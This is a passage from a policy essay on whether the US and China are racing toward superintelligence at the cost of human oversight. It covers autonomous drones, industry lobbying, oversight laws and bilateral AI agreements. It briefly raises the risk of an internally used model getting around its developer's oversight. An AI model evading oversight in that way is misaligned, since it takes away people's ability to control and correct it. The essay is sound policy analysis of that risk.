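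Their argument about delegation matters most for human oversight. They expect a military race to push people into handing too many decisions to AI. Both sides in the war in Ukraine already use drones that can find and destroy targets without explicit human permission. This is good evidence that states will remove people from individual decisions under extreme pressure, but not that they would stop choosing which drones to build.

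Graylin instead compares the situation to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but each can catch hares alone. Superintelligence is the stag, and ordinary uses of AI are the hares. In his view, the United States is pursuing superintelligence by itself while China focuses on ordinary uses. The comparison has an important flaw, because one country might well manage to build superintelligence alone. His advice to concentrate on ordinary uses until both countries understand the risks better doesn't depend on the comparison.

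### How companies promoted the race

Transformer traces the American fear of losing to China back to 2017, when China announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. Companies soon began using this fear to their advantage. That year, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch."

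Some companies used the idea of a race with China to sell to the military. Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, told a congressional committee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and his company won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022. Others used the idea to argue against regulation. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a Californian bill requiring safety tests, would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill, though not necessarily because of the warning. OpenAI's submission to the government on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and tied every proposal to it, including one for looser copyright rules.

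Companies have also used the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants to keep advanced chips from China so that America wins, while Nvidia has said that America wins by selling its technology to the world. These arguments are poor evidence of what China is doing because each one favors the business of the company making it.

Still, the story of a race could be true even if some people profit from telling it. Transformer accepts that some advocates of the race are sincere, and its main funder, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, also financed think tanks that helped shape the Biden administration's chip policy. The best evidence against the story is therefore about China's plans and spending, rather than the storytellers' motives. *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a co-author of the paper behind Transformer's article, goes further and argues that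 a race towards decisive strategic advantage is a fiction that could become true if enough people act on it.

By September 2026 the companies had lost control of the argument, and the president used it to reject their own call for a slowdown.

### Laws that pull the other way

States can also require oversight. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, describes three proposals in Congress: Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures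 would take effect only after 18 months. None of the three is law.

Individual American states have gone further:

| Law | In force | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
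| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 |

California also requires developers to explain how they deal with the risk that a model they use internally gets around their oversight. This requirement is unusually close to the danger of developers building superintelligence without human oversight. But these laws mostly make companies describe and report what they do, and the penalties are small. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, and Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

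The European Union has the most explicit rule on human oversight. Under Article 14 of its AI Act, companies must design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run power grids, so that people can understand their limits, overrule them and stop them. The rule was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 for uses like these and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts. The proposal was part of a package to make European business more competitive. The Act exempts military AI, and Article 14 does not cover an unreleased model that a developer uses only for its own research.

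China also supervises its developers closely through licensing. Baidu showed its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but had to wait months for a government licence to offer it to the public. The government mainly wants to control what chatbots tell people and keep society stable, so a licence doesn't prove that anyone can control a very capable model. But the delay suggests that Beijing wouldn't sacrifice every safeguard for speed. It also weakens the claim that American developers can't accept rules because their Chinese competitors have none.

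### What the two governments have agreed

Presidents Xi and Biden agreed in 2024 that people must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons, according to The Standard. Little followed until May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing and the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). In September they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence", so the name does not mean that the two sides are negotiating about superintelligence.

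Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). Bessent said afterwards that both had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)). The word "major" may also exempt drones that choose small targets by themselves.

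In February the US government punished Anthropic for refusing to let it use Claude in fully autonomous weapons, but in November it presented human involvement in military decisions as an achievement of the president's trip. The two positions are compatible if the government objects less to human control than to a company imposing it.

No agreement between the two governments limits how capable an AI system may become. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its chip controls again, extending them to foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding after an accident like the attack on Hugging Face, but it doesn't let either country see whether the other has slowed down. They would need to see that to escape an assurance game.

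### What a race to superintelligence would look like

ChinaTalk suggested watching for two changes in China: the government or large investors pooling resources on a massive scale, and a different tone in public statements. The same signs, and a few others, can be checked for both countries:

| Sign of a state racing to superintelligence | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders make it an official goal | An advisory commission proposed a race to AGI; the president wants to "win AI" | The five-year plan mentions exploring general AI |
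| The state pools chips and researchers in one project | No, private companies build separately | No, chips are spread over many sites |
| The state gets its developers every chip it can | Largely leaves this to companies, and restricts sales to China | Limits its own companies' purchases |
| The state removes safety checks to save time | Keeps reviews voluntary, but banned two models for two weeks | Reviews models before public release |
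| The state presses developers to give up control | Yes, over a contractual limit on autonomous weapons | No public case |

There is plenty of evidence that the United States and China compete in AI, some evidence that American companies are racing to superintelligence with their government's approval, and very little that the Chinese state is racing to build it. The evidence that either state would give up human oversight to build superintelligence first is even weaker. It consists mainly of Hegseth's remark about imperfect alignment and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, both of which concern the military use of existing AI.

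A secret project could change this assessment, and a government that had decided to race would have good reason to deny it. Expensive actions are the hardest signs to fake. If Beijing suddenly let its companies buy as many H200s as Nvidia would sell and moved the chips to a few large sites, its cautious plans would no longer be reassuring. The equivalent in the United States would be the government taking charge of a leading developer's training runs and telling its staff to skip the tests.
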